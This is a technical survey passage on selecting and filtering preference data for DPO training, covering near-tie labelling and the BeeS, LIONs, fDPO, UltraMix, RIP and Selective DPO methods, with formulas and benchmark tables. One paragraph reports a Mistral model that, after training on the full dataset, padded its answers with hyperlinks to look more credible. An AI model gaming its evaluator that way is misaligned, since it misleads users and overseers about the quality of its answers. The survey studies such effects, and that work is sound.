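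The proofs cover a single prompt with a short list of responses, and Li and Yan did not test their method on language models. A language model also generalizes between similar texts, so it may escape such a trap more easily. Still, a rule can only compare responses that have been generated. Asghari and colleagues' method draws all sixteen candidates from the current model, so they too would rarely include a good response that the model has almost stopped writing.

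### Whether people can label near-ties

The little direct evidence on repeated judgements suggests that people are less consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs twice, three days apart. When they had first called one response much better, they chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (59 percent) when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless excluded all the "slightly better" labels, which they had paid for, from their tests of reward models.

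Inconsistency alone doesn't refute the case for near-ties. Bradley-Terry already expects people to split evenly when two responses are equally good, and the Fisher information of 0.25 takes that into account. The calculation fails if people stop comparing the responses and guess. If a fraction *g* of the answers on an even pair are guesses, the information per label falls to

$$0.25\,(1-g)^2\,z^2$$

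With *g* = 0.2 this is 0.16*z*², the same as for a pair that people judge carefully and in which one response has an 80 percent chance of being preferred. So if more than one in five answers on near-ties are guesses, the clearer pair is the better one to label. A single label can't show whether someone guessed, because careful answers and guesses both split evenly on a near-tie.

Near-ties may also take longer to judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every pair as equally expensive, although some are harder to judge. If a pair with even odds takes 56 percent longer than one with 80 percent odds, its advantage per hour of annotation disappears, even if annotators never guess.

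Consistent biases are a more serious problem because extra labels don't average them out. Suppose one response is better by 0.2 units of reward, but people give the other an undeserved bonus of 0.5 for being longer. The worse response then wins 57 percent of the time. If the better response's true advantage were 3, it would still win 92 percent of the time, so the same bias would rarely change the label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

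An even split can also come from people with firm but opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements between annotators to length, format, personal taste and the way a model refuses a request, among other causes. Experts often disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and all three agreed on only 57.8 percent of the pairs. They agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

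Some evidence suggests that people handle ambiguity better than model judges do. In *Aya Model* (2024), people judged responses to the same 100 prompts twice in each of five languages and agreed with each other 67.4 percent of the time on average. On more ambiguous comparisons, this agreement fell less than their agreement with GPT-4 did. However, the paper measured ambiguity by how evenly two models were matched overall, not by how close the individual pairs were.

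Research on robots suggests a way to avoid the hardest pairs while keeping informative ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses comparisons by information gain, the quantity that BALD uses. This favors questions whose answers the learner can't predict but a person can give easily. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an earlier rule that ignored how hard a question is for the person. That rule produced choices between nearly indistinguishable robot movements, while information gain produced questions that were easy to answer.

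Asghari and colleagues' variance rule also skips pairs on which every ensemble member predicts an even split. But this protection depends on how well the ensemble recognizes real ties, and Asghari and colleagues tested it only with a simulated annotator, whose labels contain no errors from fatigue or guessing.

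## Filtering labelled pairs by reward margin: the BeeS experiments

A team that already has its labels can still choose which of them to train on. One UltraFeedback prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests only a short answer. GPT-4 gave the correct response, "LaVern Baker", 2.75 points, but gave 3.25 to a response that named Cher and then started on an unrelated question. A model trained on that pair learns to prefer the wrong answer, as Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025).

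Nobody knows how common such labels are. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score both responses in each pair from five public datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the response labelled as better got the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, and some pairs are so close that either order is defensible.

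*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called BeeS that removes mislabelled pairs and close ones. It measures how strongly two models agree with each label, and DPO then trains on the few percent of pairs with the strongest agreement. The detailed results below come from the preprint, which calls the filter DM-MUL.

### Why noisy labels shrink the learned reward

The theory behind BeeS, like APO's, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that each judgement contains an error ζ, so a response whose true reward is higher by a margin *m* is preferred with probability σ(*m* + ζ). The model being trained has no term for ζ, so training can fit the labels only by adjusting the weights.

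For positive margins, the sigmoid flattens as the margin grows. An error that widens the margin therefore raises the win probability by less than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. Suppose every pair has a true margin of 2, and ζ is +2 or −2 with equal odds. The better response then wins 98 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(4) + \sigma(0)\big] = 0.74 = \sigma(1.05), \qquad \text{whereas} \quad \sigma(2) = 0.88$$

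The model learns a margin of 1.05 instead of 2, so its weights are about half as large as they should be. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. If the errors were so large that every label was as likely to be wrong as right, the best-fitting weights would be zero.

Selecting wide margins has the opposite effect, parameter inflation. If the developer keeps only the pairs whose margin looks wide with the error included, the surviving errors are mostly positive, and few of the labels are reversed:

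| Training pairs | Labels for the better response | Margin learned |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 88% | 2.00 |
| Errors of +2 or −2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Only the pairs with an error of +2 | 98% | 4.00 |

In this example filtering overcorrects, making the learned margin twice the true one, and the error can be larger on a real dataset. If none of the selected labels contradicts the features, larger weights always reduce the loss, so no best fit exists. Twenty pairs from the last row have a 70 percent chance of containing no label that favors the worse response. A filter that removes contradictory labels makes this more likely, and Deng and colleagues say that regularization or early stopping is then indispensable.

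The theory doesn't determine what share of the pairs to keep, and it doesn't rule out a simpler remedy. If noise only shrank all the weights by the same factor, the developer could keep all the data and lower β. A model whose weights are all half their proper size still ranks every pair correctly. In DPO, the ideal model depends on the reward divided by β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

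Deng and colleagues ran experiments that allow a rough check of this. They trained on responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to the UltraFeedback prompts, with β at 0.1 and at 0.01. They don't name the model in the second set of runs, but the scores fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for response length.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 32.3 | 38.7 |
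| Pairs chosen by BeeS | 36.4 | 43.7 |

Lowering β gained 6.3 points on the whole dataset, more than the 4.1 points the filter gained at the original β. But the filter still added 5 points at the lower β, so rescaling the reward can't account for all of its benefit. The most likely explanation is that the filter removes pairs with wrong labels.

Training at the low β could also overshoot. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on wide-margin pairs from UltraFeedback for two passes at β = 0.01, some answers degenerated into repeated tokens, and win rates fell by more than 10 points. During the Mistral run, the log probability of the preferred responses dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the two widens, so training can lower both. Using a smaller learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented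 the breakdown.

### How BeeS scores a pair

The filter has five steps:

1. Draw 2,000 labelled pairs at random and train a small model on them with DPO. Deng and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.
2. For every pair in the dataset, subtract the small model's implicit reward for the rejected response from its implicit reward for the preferred one. This is the implicit margin.
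3. Do the same with the scores of an existing reward model, here one from Skywork with 8 billion parameters. This is the external margin.
4. Convert each margin into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Combine the two numbers and keep the pairs with the highest results.

Both margins depend on the label. A negative margin means that the scoring model prefers the response the annotator rejected.

Step 4 draws a straight line between a lower limit *M*₁ and an upper limit *M*₂. Margins below *M*₁ become 0 and margins above *M*₂ become 1:

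$$p(m) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{m - M_1}{M_2 - M_1}\right)\right)$$

Deng and colleagues set *M*₁ to −2 and placed *M*₂ near the top of each dataset's range, where only a few pairs remain. Step 5 treats the two results as probabilities that the label is right:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}}}{p_{\text{ex}}\,p_{\text{im}} + (1 - p_{\text{ex}})(1 - p_{\text{im}})}$$

Bayes' rule gives this formula for combining two independent sources on a question that starts at even odds. With 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78, so two sources that moderately support the label give stronger support together than either does alone. With 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5, because the two sources cancel out. The table shows the calculation for four invented pairs with *M*₂ = 8 and includes DM-ADD, a simpler version that adds the margins.

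| | External margin | Implicit margin | *p*_ex | *p*_im | Combined | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 5 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 9 |
| Pair B | 7 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Pair C | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Pair D | 7.5 | −2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Adding the margins ranks pair D above pair C because D's one very wide margin offsets its negative one. BeeS ranks pair D last because a margin of −2 or less from either source rules the pair out, whatever the other margin is.

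The numbers from step 4 are useful for ranking but aren't real probabilities. With these limits, a margin of 3 becomes 0.5, while Bradley-Terry would turn it into 0.95. The assumption of independence is also odd, because two good measures of whether a label is right should both be high on correct labels and low on wrong ones, and so should correlate. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two margins on four datasets and took this as a reason to combine them. It suggests instead that at least one margin is a weak measure of correctness, or that the two measure different qualities.

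Implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly. A developer can therefore compute the margins with a small model and use the selected pairs to train a larger one.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback against all of it

*Less is More* reports in its abstract that training on a tenth of UltraFeedback improves AlpacaEval 2.0 results by 3 to 8 percent across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The preprint, which has no Qwen results, gives a wider range. Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 of about 60,000 pairs and compared BeeS with the whole dataset, with 6,000 random pairs and with each margin on its own. In the last three rows, an Instruct model of the same family generated the responses, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and worst of five. All figures are win rates adjusted for length.

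| Model and source of responses | Start | Whole dataset | Random tenth | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base, UltraFeedback | 9.6 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.9 | 28.6 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base, Llama responses | 9.6 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama responses | 22.9 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 |
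| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral responses | 17.1 | 18.0 | 19.4 | – | – | 26.0 |

BeeS beat the whole dataset by 2 to 8 points in four of the five settings and matched it in the other. It beat the random tenth in all five, by 5 to 10 points. In the first three rows, the random tenth did much worse than the whole dataset, so an oversized dataset can't explain these results, although it could explain most of ADPO's apparent saving.

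Deng and colleagues ran each setting once because they considered such experiments expensive and relatively robust. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and that limited number alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 2-point leads over training on the whole dataset could be due to chance, but the leads over random selection are too large for that, unless results varied a great deal between training runs.

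BeeS's largest gain was on Mistral, partly because training on the whole dataset went wrong. The resulting model filled its answers with hyperlinks, apparently because this made them look more credible, and their average length rose from 1,676 characters to 4,189. Models trained on BeeS's pairs didn't do this, but neither did the model trained on a random tenth of the data. Its answers averaged 1,621 characters, and it beat the whole-dataset model by 1.4 points. Some of the improvement over the whole dataset therefore came simply from training on less data.

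Combining the margins made less difference than using a margin at all. In the four settings where the table reports both single margins, BeeS beat the better one by 0.2 to 1.3 points in three and lost to it by 1.4 in the fourth. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the source of the responses mattered more than the filter. The model scored 31.5 after training on a random tenth of the Llama responses, and 28.3 after training on BeeS's selection from the original UltraFeedback.

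Wide-margin pairs may also help, apart from any effect of noise, because a response that scores far above the other is probably good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the preferred response matters most. A baseline that kept the pairs with the highest-scoring preferred responses, whatever the margin, would help separate this explanation from the one based on noise.

Deng and colleagues also used the selected pairs with IPO, KTO and SLiC, which apply different losses to preference data. Training on the selected tenth beat training on the whole dataset under all three methods, by more than 12 points with IPO.

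### Results on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH

Deng and colleagues also tested much smaller subsets with Llama-3.2-3B. They selected 2,000 pairs from each of TL;DR (Reddit summaries), Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which was between 2 and 3 percent of each dataset. GPT-4 judged the trained models on 400 prompts each for TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, and on the original AlpacaEval for UltraFeedback.

| | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
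|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34.0 | 70.3 | 61.5 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Widest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Widest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| DM-ADD | 63.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 87.3 | 90.7 |

On TL;DR, training on the pairs BeeS selected beat training on the whole dataset by 46 points, but training on 2,000 random pairs also beat the whole dataset, by 10 points. The whole dataset is a poor baseline here because training on all 92,858 comparisons had hardly improved the model. BeeS's lead over random selection was 37 points, still the largest in any of these experiments.

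On Anthropic-HH, training on the whole dataset gave the best result. BeeS scored almost 5 points lower and only 3 points higher than random choice, a difference within the sampling error for 400 prompts. The implicit margin alone matched the whole dataset, while the external margin alone did slightly worse than random choice. Deng and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model was unfamiliar with the kind of preference in this dataset. The small model had at least been trained on 2,000 of the dataset's own labels.

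These results support combining margins more strongly than the AlpacaEval 2.0 results do. The external margin did much better than the implicit margin on TL;DR, but the reverse was true on Anthropic-HH, so a developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which to trust. BeeS did well above the worse margin on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, all the margin filters did about equally well.

Deng and colleagues also trained on the pairs the filters would discard. On UltraFeedback, pairs with external margins near zero raised the win rate from 61.5 to 73.3, less than random pairs did. Pairs with the most negative margins, whose labels contradicted the reward model, lowered it to 25.8. Removing only the contradicted pairs would keep perhaps three quarters of the dataset and show how much of the filters' gain comes from excluding them.

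It is less clear that the contradicted labels are wrong. People labelled the pairs in TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, a reward model flagged the labels that looked doubtful, and GPT-4 judged the results. If people like something in a summary that both models undervalue, the filter will discard the labels that reflect that preference, and GPT-4 will rate the result as an improvement. The 37-point lead on TL;DR shows that BeeS made the summaries better by GPT-4's standards, but human judges would be needed to test whether readers agree.

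### What the filter saved

BeeS reduced the number of training pairs but increased the number of responses scored. It saved no labels, because it needs each pair's label to compute either margin. If people had labelled UltraFeedback at about $0.67 a pair, an estimate that Lee and colleagues cite, the 55,000 discarded labels would have cost about $37,000.

The saving in computing is modest by comparison. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback took Deng and colleagues about nine hours on four A100 GPUs, or 36 GPU-hours. Training on a tenth of the pairs should take about 3.5 GPU-hours. In a later experiment, scoring 100,000 responses with a reward model took 8 GPU-hours, so computing the external margins for 61,000 pairs would take about 10. Filtering therefore saves at most 23 GPU-hours, and training the small model and computing the implicit margins would reduce that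 further. A team that trains several models on the same subset needs to score the pairs only once.

The later experiment ran three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses each round. Every round used 20,000 prompts with five responses each. A reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and BeeS kept 5,000 of the 20,000 resulting pairs.

| Win rate adjusted for length | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
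|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all pairs | 17.6 | 40.5 |
| Round 1, BeeS | 16.4 | 42.2 |
| Round 3, all pairs | 29.0 | 44.5 |
| Round 3, BeeS | 32.3 | 48.5 |

(The preprint's introduction gives the last figure as the raw win rate, which its table puts at 55.0.)

Training on a quarter of the pairs therefore beat training on all of them by 3 to 4 points. The reward model had already labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, so the filter probably found few reversed labels and mostly removed pairs with similar scores. Deng and colleagues say such pairs arise when a prompt has one obvious answer or is too hard for the model. They did not test a random quarter of the pairs. Random pairs had nearly matched the whole dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Llama responses, so a random quarter might have matched the unfiltered run here too, though not beaten it.

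Each round still had to generate and score all 100,000 responses. Generation took about 1.5 hours and scoring about two. At the speed of the earlier training runs, one pass over 20,000 pairs would take another 1.5 hours, and one pass over 5,000 would take about 0.4 hours. So the filter saved roughly an hour of a five-hour round, minus the time spent computing the implicit margins.

### Screening pairs before anyone labels them

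A filter saves labels only if it selects pairs before they are labelled. Each of the two scoring models can give a probability that response A beats response B without a label, but step 4 would need a symmetric conversion, such as the sigmoid, because the preferred response isn't known yet. The formula from step 5 can then combine the two probabilities, and the developer would send a pair for labelling only if the result was close to 0 or 1. The developer would still have to pay for the small model's 2,000 seed labels, unless they relied on the external margin alone.

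Lee and colleagues put the cost of a machine-made reference for scoring one prompt's responses at about half a cent. If the responses already existed, screening ten pairs this way for each one labelled would add about 5 cents to the cost of a 67-cent label.

However, screening can't identify in advance the pairs whose labels will contradict the scoring models, and those pairs did the most harm in the BeeS experiments. The developer could discard them after labelling. If one label in ten contradicted the prediction, getting 6,000 usable pairs would take about 6,700 labels instead of 61,000. But the remaining labels would all match the models' predictions, so the only benefit of buying labels over using the predictions would be to catch wrong predictions. That may still be worthwhile, because in early experiments for ActiveUltraFeedback, labels from a Skywork reward model produced worse language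 models than labels from a large judge.

Lee and colleagues tested a filter that ignores the labels, and their results are discouraging for wide margins. They scored the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. The third of the prompts with the widest spread of scores formed one group, and they split the rest into prompts with high and low average scores. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each group with DPO, using the existing labels. These are average AlpacaEval win rates over three runs. (The text describes them as SimPO runs, but the numbers match the DPO results.)

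| Prompts kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 18.0 |
| Random third | 13.2 |
| Widest spread | 8.8 |
| Narrower spread, high average | 16.8 |
| Narrower spread, low average | 11.9 |

The third of prompts with the widest spread did worse than random choice. With Mistral-7B, it matched random choice on AlpacaEval but scored 7 and 14 points lower on two other tests. The best third consisted of prompts whose responses were all fairly good, which again suggests that the quality of the preferred response matters more than the margin.

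This result suggests that the benefit of wide margins may depend on checking them against the labels, but it isn't a direct test of BeeS without labels. Similarity to a reference answer is a cruder measure than a reward model's score, and the spread of four responses can differ from the gap between the two in the training pair. Lee and colleagues also kept the pairs whose labels contradicted the scores.

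Methods that choose pairs before labelling mostly don't look for wide margins. Shen and colleagues, for instance, prefer moderate reward differences. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which pairs a team with many generated responses and no labels should send to annotators in a first batch. They measure how well the parameters that matter for the final DPO model could be estimated from a set of comparisons, and prove that this measure controls both the best achievable result and the unavoidable loss. On IMDb and Anthropic-HH, their method needed fewer labels than common selection rules. Filters for labelled data don't all prefer wide margins either. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with small implicit margins.

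Another way to save human labels is to start with cheap machine labels and use reward margins to find the doubtful ones. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs labelled by a language model, uses it to find pairs that may be mislabelled, and has people label only those. BeeS would discard the same pairs. For a team with a small annotation budget, these pairs may be the ones most worth paying people to label, because human labels are most likely to differ from the machine's on them.

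## Filters tested against the full dataset

BeeS removes pairs whose labels look wrong or whose responses are too close. Other filters remove pairs with a poor preferred response, prompts that no model could answer well, or pairs too hard for the model to learn from. One filter often keeps pairs that another discards.

### A tenfold larger random sample

*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 264,000 pairs from six public datasets, including Anthropic-HH, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. It trained Gemma-2B with DPO on 10,000 pairs chosen by each of five filters, and on random samples of 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. Four of the filters came from earlier work and ranked data by response length, response quality, variety of prompts or a mixture of these. *LIONs* introduced the fifth, A2, which drops pairs whose responses differ in score by less than 2, groups the rest by score difference, and takes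 the pairs with the best preferred responses from each group.

The 100,000 random pairs outperformed every filter on both OpenLLM, an average of knowledge, reasoning and math tests, and Arena-Hard, a win rate on 500 difficult user requests. Among the filters, only A2 was competitive with 10,000 random pairs on both benchmarks.

| Training data | OpenLLM | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.67 | 8.8 |
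| 10,000 random pairs | 55.31 | 12.7 |
| 100,000 random pairs | 55.96 | 14.9 |
| 10,000 random pairs, then 10,000 on-policy pairs | 55.32 | 14.6 |

Training on a random tenth of the larger sample produced about half of the larger sample's gain on OpenLLM and almost two thirds on Arena-Hard. Training longer on that tenth didn't close the gap, because performance soon leveled off.

Yu, Wu and colleagues conclude that quantity and diversity matter, and that the best data may depend on the model. Filtering a mixture of datasets can easily reduce its diversity. For example, TL;DR supplied 28 percent of the pool, and a rule that keeps the longest responses would probably discard most of its short summaries.

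The test is hard because a filter had to make up for using only a tenth of the data. It is strong evidence against cutting a varied mixture to 10,000 pairs, but weaker evidence about removing the worst third. The last row of the table shows an alternative to filtering, which is to add 10,000 pairs of the model's own responses, labelled by the reward model PairRM. This nearly matched the large sample on Arena-Hard but did not improve the OpenLLM score.

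### Preferred responses that aren't good enough

A preference label can be correct even when both responses are poor. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) introduces fDPO, which removes pairs whose preferred response is worse than what the model already writes. Before each pass over the data, the model writes one response to every prompt, and a reward model scores both that response and the preferred one from the dataset. If the model's response scores higher, fDPO permanently discards the pair.

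The standard for keeping a pair therefore rises during training. Suppose a preferred response scores 1.2. The filter keeps the pair before the first pass if the model's response scores 0.8, but drops it before the second if a new response scores 1.5. Because each decision depends on a single random response, an unusually high-scoring one can remove a useful pair.

The reasoning starts from DPO's gradient, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Lowering the probability of one good response does little harm, because the model can still write many others. Raising the probability of a bad response is worse, because probabilities sum to one and the good responses become less likely.

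Morimura and colleagues tested fDPO on 20,000 pairs from AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They also tested it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH data, after adding responses that the model generated before preference training. Poor responses hurt DPO more than they hurt training with a separate reward model, and fDPO beat ordinary DPO on data of mixed quality. They compared fDPO with DPO and with reinforcement learning using a reward model, but not with training on a random subset the same size as the one fDPO kept.

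The rule also conflicts with the Delta Learning Hypothesis, in which Geng and colleagues improved a model using pairs whose responses both came from weaker models. fDPO would discard many of these pairs. Both results could hold if the model learns something consistent from the gap between the responses in those pairs, while the poor responses in a mixed dataset are bad in many unrelated ways.

### UltraMix and the pairs its first version left out

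Djuhera and colleagues combined several tests to filter five public datasets. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated each prompt's quality and difficulty, and a reward model scored both responses. For the first version of their mixture, UltraMix, they kept pairs whose prompts were rated good or excellent and harder than very easy, if the preferred response scored higher than the other. The preferred response also had to score above the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for the code dataset. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs.

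This version did poorly on code and on following instructions, and it had lost many prompts that asked for information or reasoning. They added 17,000 math and code pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with high reward scores but only average prompts. The table shows average scores on 14 tests, compared with TuluDPO, the best of the five original datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
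|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more math and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested. The first version gained only 0.2 points over TuluDPO on Llama and did worse on two smaller models. So strict filtering contributed less than restoring 20,000 pairs from the missing categories. The last 3,000 pairs, less than 2 percent of the mixture, raised Llama's average by 0.7 points.

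Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing which tests the first version did badly on, then reported the final scores on the same tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those tests. UltraMix also draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO, but their main tables compare it with each dataset separately. A fairer comparison would be with all five datasets combined and with 190,000 pairs drawn from them at random.

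### Removing whole prompts

If a user writes "fix this" and attaches nothing, some responses will ask what to fix and others will guess. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, use such variation to find bad prompts. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt only if it meets three conditions:

- The rejected response has a high reward.
- The rejected response is long.
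- The gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses is small.

In the main RIP experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst response to each prompt. With the cutoff for each of its three conditions set at the median, RIP kept 4,538 prompts, or 23 percent. Three independent conditions would have kept about 12.5 percent, so the conditions overlap considerably.

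They repeated the test with a larger model, and with HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. The first figure in each cell is for all pairs and the second is for RIP's selection. AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are adjusted for length, and WildBench is another test of open-ended answers.

| Data and model | Pairs kept | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama-3.1-8B | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 → 57.8 | 37.9 → 43.1 | 41.5 → 45.6 |
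| WildChat, Llama-3.3-70B | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |

As a random baseline, Yu, Yuan and colleagues also trained on smaller numbers of unfiltered WildChat prompts. RIP did significantly better at every size. Another filter used a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to judge only the prompts, and it kept about as many of them as RIP. The model trained on those prompts scored 45.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, below the unfiltered run, but its 42.0 on Arena-Hard was only about a point behind RIP.

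Some of RIP's gain may come from avoiding abnormal rejected responses, the problem Xiao and colleagues found when they used the worst of many samples. When Yu, Yuan and colleagues kept all 20,000 WildChat prompts but took the rejected response from the bottom quarter of the samples instead of using the worst one, Arena-Hard rose to 40.7 and WildBench to 44.5. That is about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and almost three quarters of its gain on WildBench. AlpacaEval 2.0 didn't improve.

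RIP removed every prompt that GPT-4 or Llama refused on safety grounds, about 12 percent of the unfiltered set, because refusals are short and score badly. Yu, Yuan and colleagues treat this as an advantage but recommend separate safety tests. A team that wants to teach a model when to refuse should check for this effect, because it would lose the examples it needs.

The filter adds almost no computing here because the responses and scores already exist. Producing them took much more, since the 4,538 final pairs required 1.28 million responses. A smaller model can do this work for a larger one. When the 8-billion-parameter model chose the prompts for the 70-billion-parameter model, the larger model still got three quarters of the AlpacaEval gain and half of the Arena-Hard gain.

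*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies RIP's three conditions to longer user conversations. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) proposes improving poor instructions instead of discarding them. It argues, similarly to RIP, that a better instruction raises the quality of the worst responses, which narrows the gap and makes the pair more informative.

### Pairs too hard for the model

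Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that even correctly labelled pairs can do harm if they exceed the model's ability. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one model on each with DPO.
2. Compute each model's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
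4. Train a new model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

Since the DPO loss falls as the implicit margin widens, Selective DPO keeps roughly the pairs with the widest implicit margins. It requires six training runs on half the data before the final run, so it takes about 3.5 times as much training as ordinary DPO.

The difficulty of a preference pair is fairly stable across models and training samples. In 40 runs that varied both, Gao and colleagues recorded when models learned to rank the two responses correctly in each of 300 unseen pairs. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, and the loss correlated with that order at about 0.93.

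On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 15.1 to 27.1 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for Llama-3-8B. The baseline DPO scores came from another paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gain. The controlled runs in the Selective DPO paper are better evidence. All of them used the learning rate tuned for DPO on the full dataset, which favors the baseline, yet including the hard half of the data still lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent on average across four models.

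Those runs also provide a rough random baseline, because their win rates were plotted throughout training. Halfway through its single pass, a run in random order has seen a random half of the data. The runs on easier pairs did better across all four models, both on UltraFeedback and on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

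However, the hard pairs included much of the math. Mistral-7B scored 40.7 on GSM8K before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but the other three models also scored between 1 and 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

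### Keeping the hard pairs instead

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin recommend the opposite. They compute each pair's implicit margin with a Llama model that has already had preference training, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets and compared their rule with Selective DPO's, which also kept 10% of the data. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates. The model's win rate before this training was 2.57.

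| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Smallest margins | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

The tenth of the pairs with the smallest margins averaged 19.2, compared with 18.3 for all the pairs and 18.1 for a random tenth. Because the random tenth scored almost as well as the full dataset, almost all of the tenfold reduction is possible without a selection rule. Selecting by margin added about one point over random choice, which is less than the sampling error on any single dataset, though it did better on all four.

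Selecting the data with the smallest margins helped reward models more. Qi, Xu and Jin trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Accuracy averaged 73.7 percent when the model was trained on the smallest-margin tenth of the data, compared with 71.2 percent for a random tenth and 74.4 percent for the full datasets.

Their explanation is that DPO gives larger gradients to pairs with small margins. But those margins come from the model used to select the pairs, and at the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same gradient weight in the model being trained.

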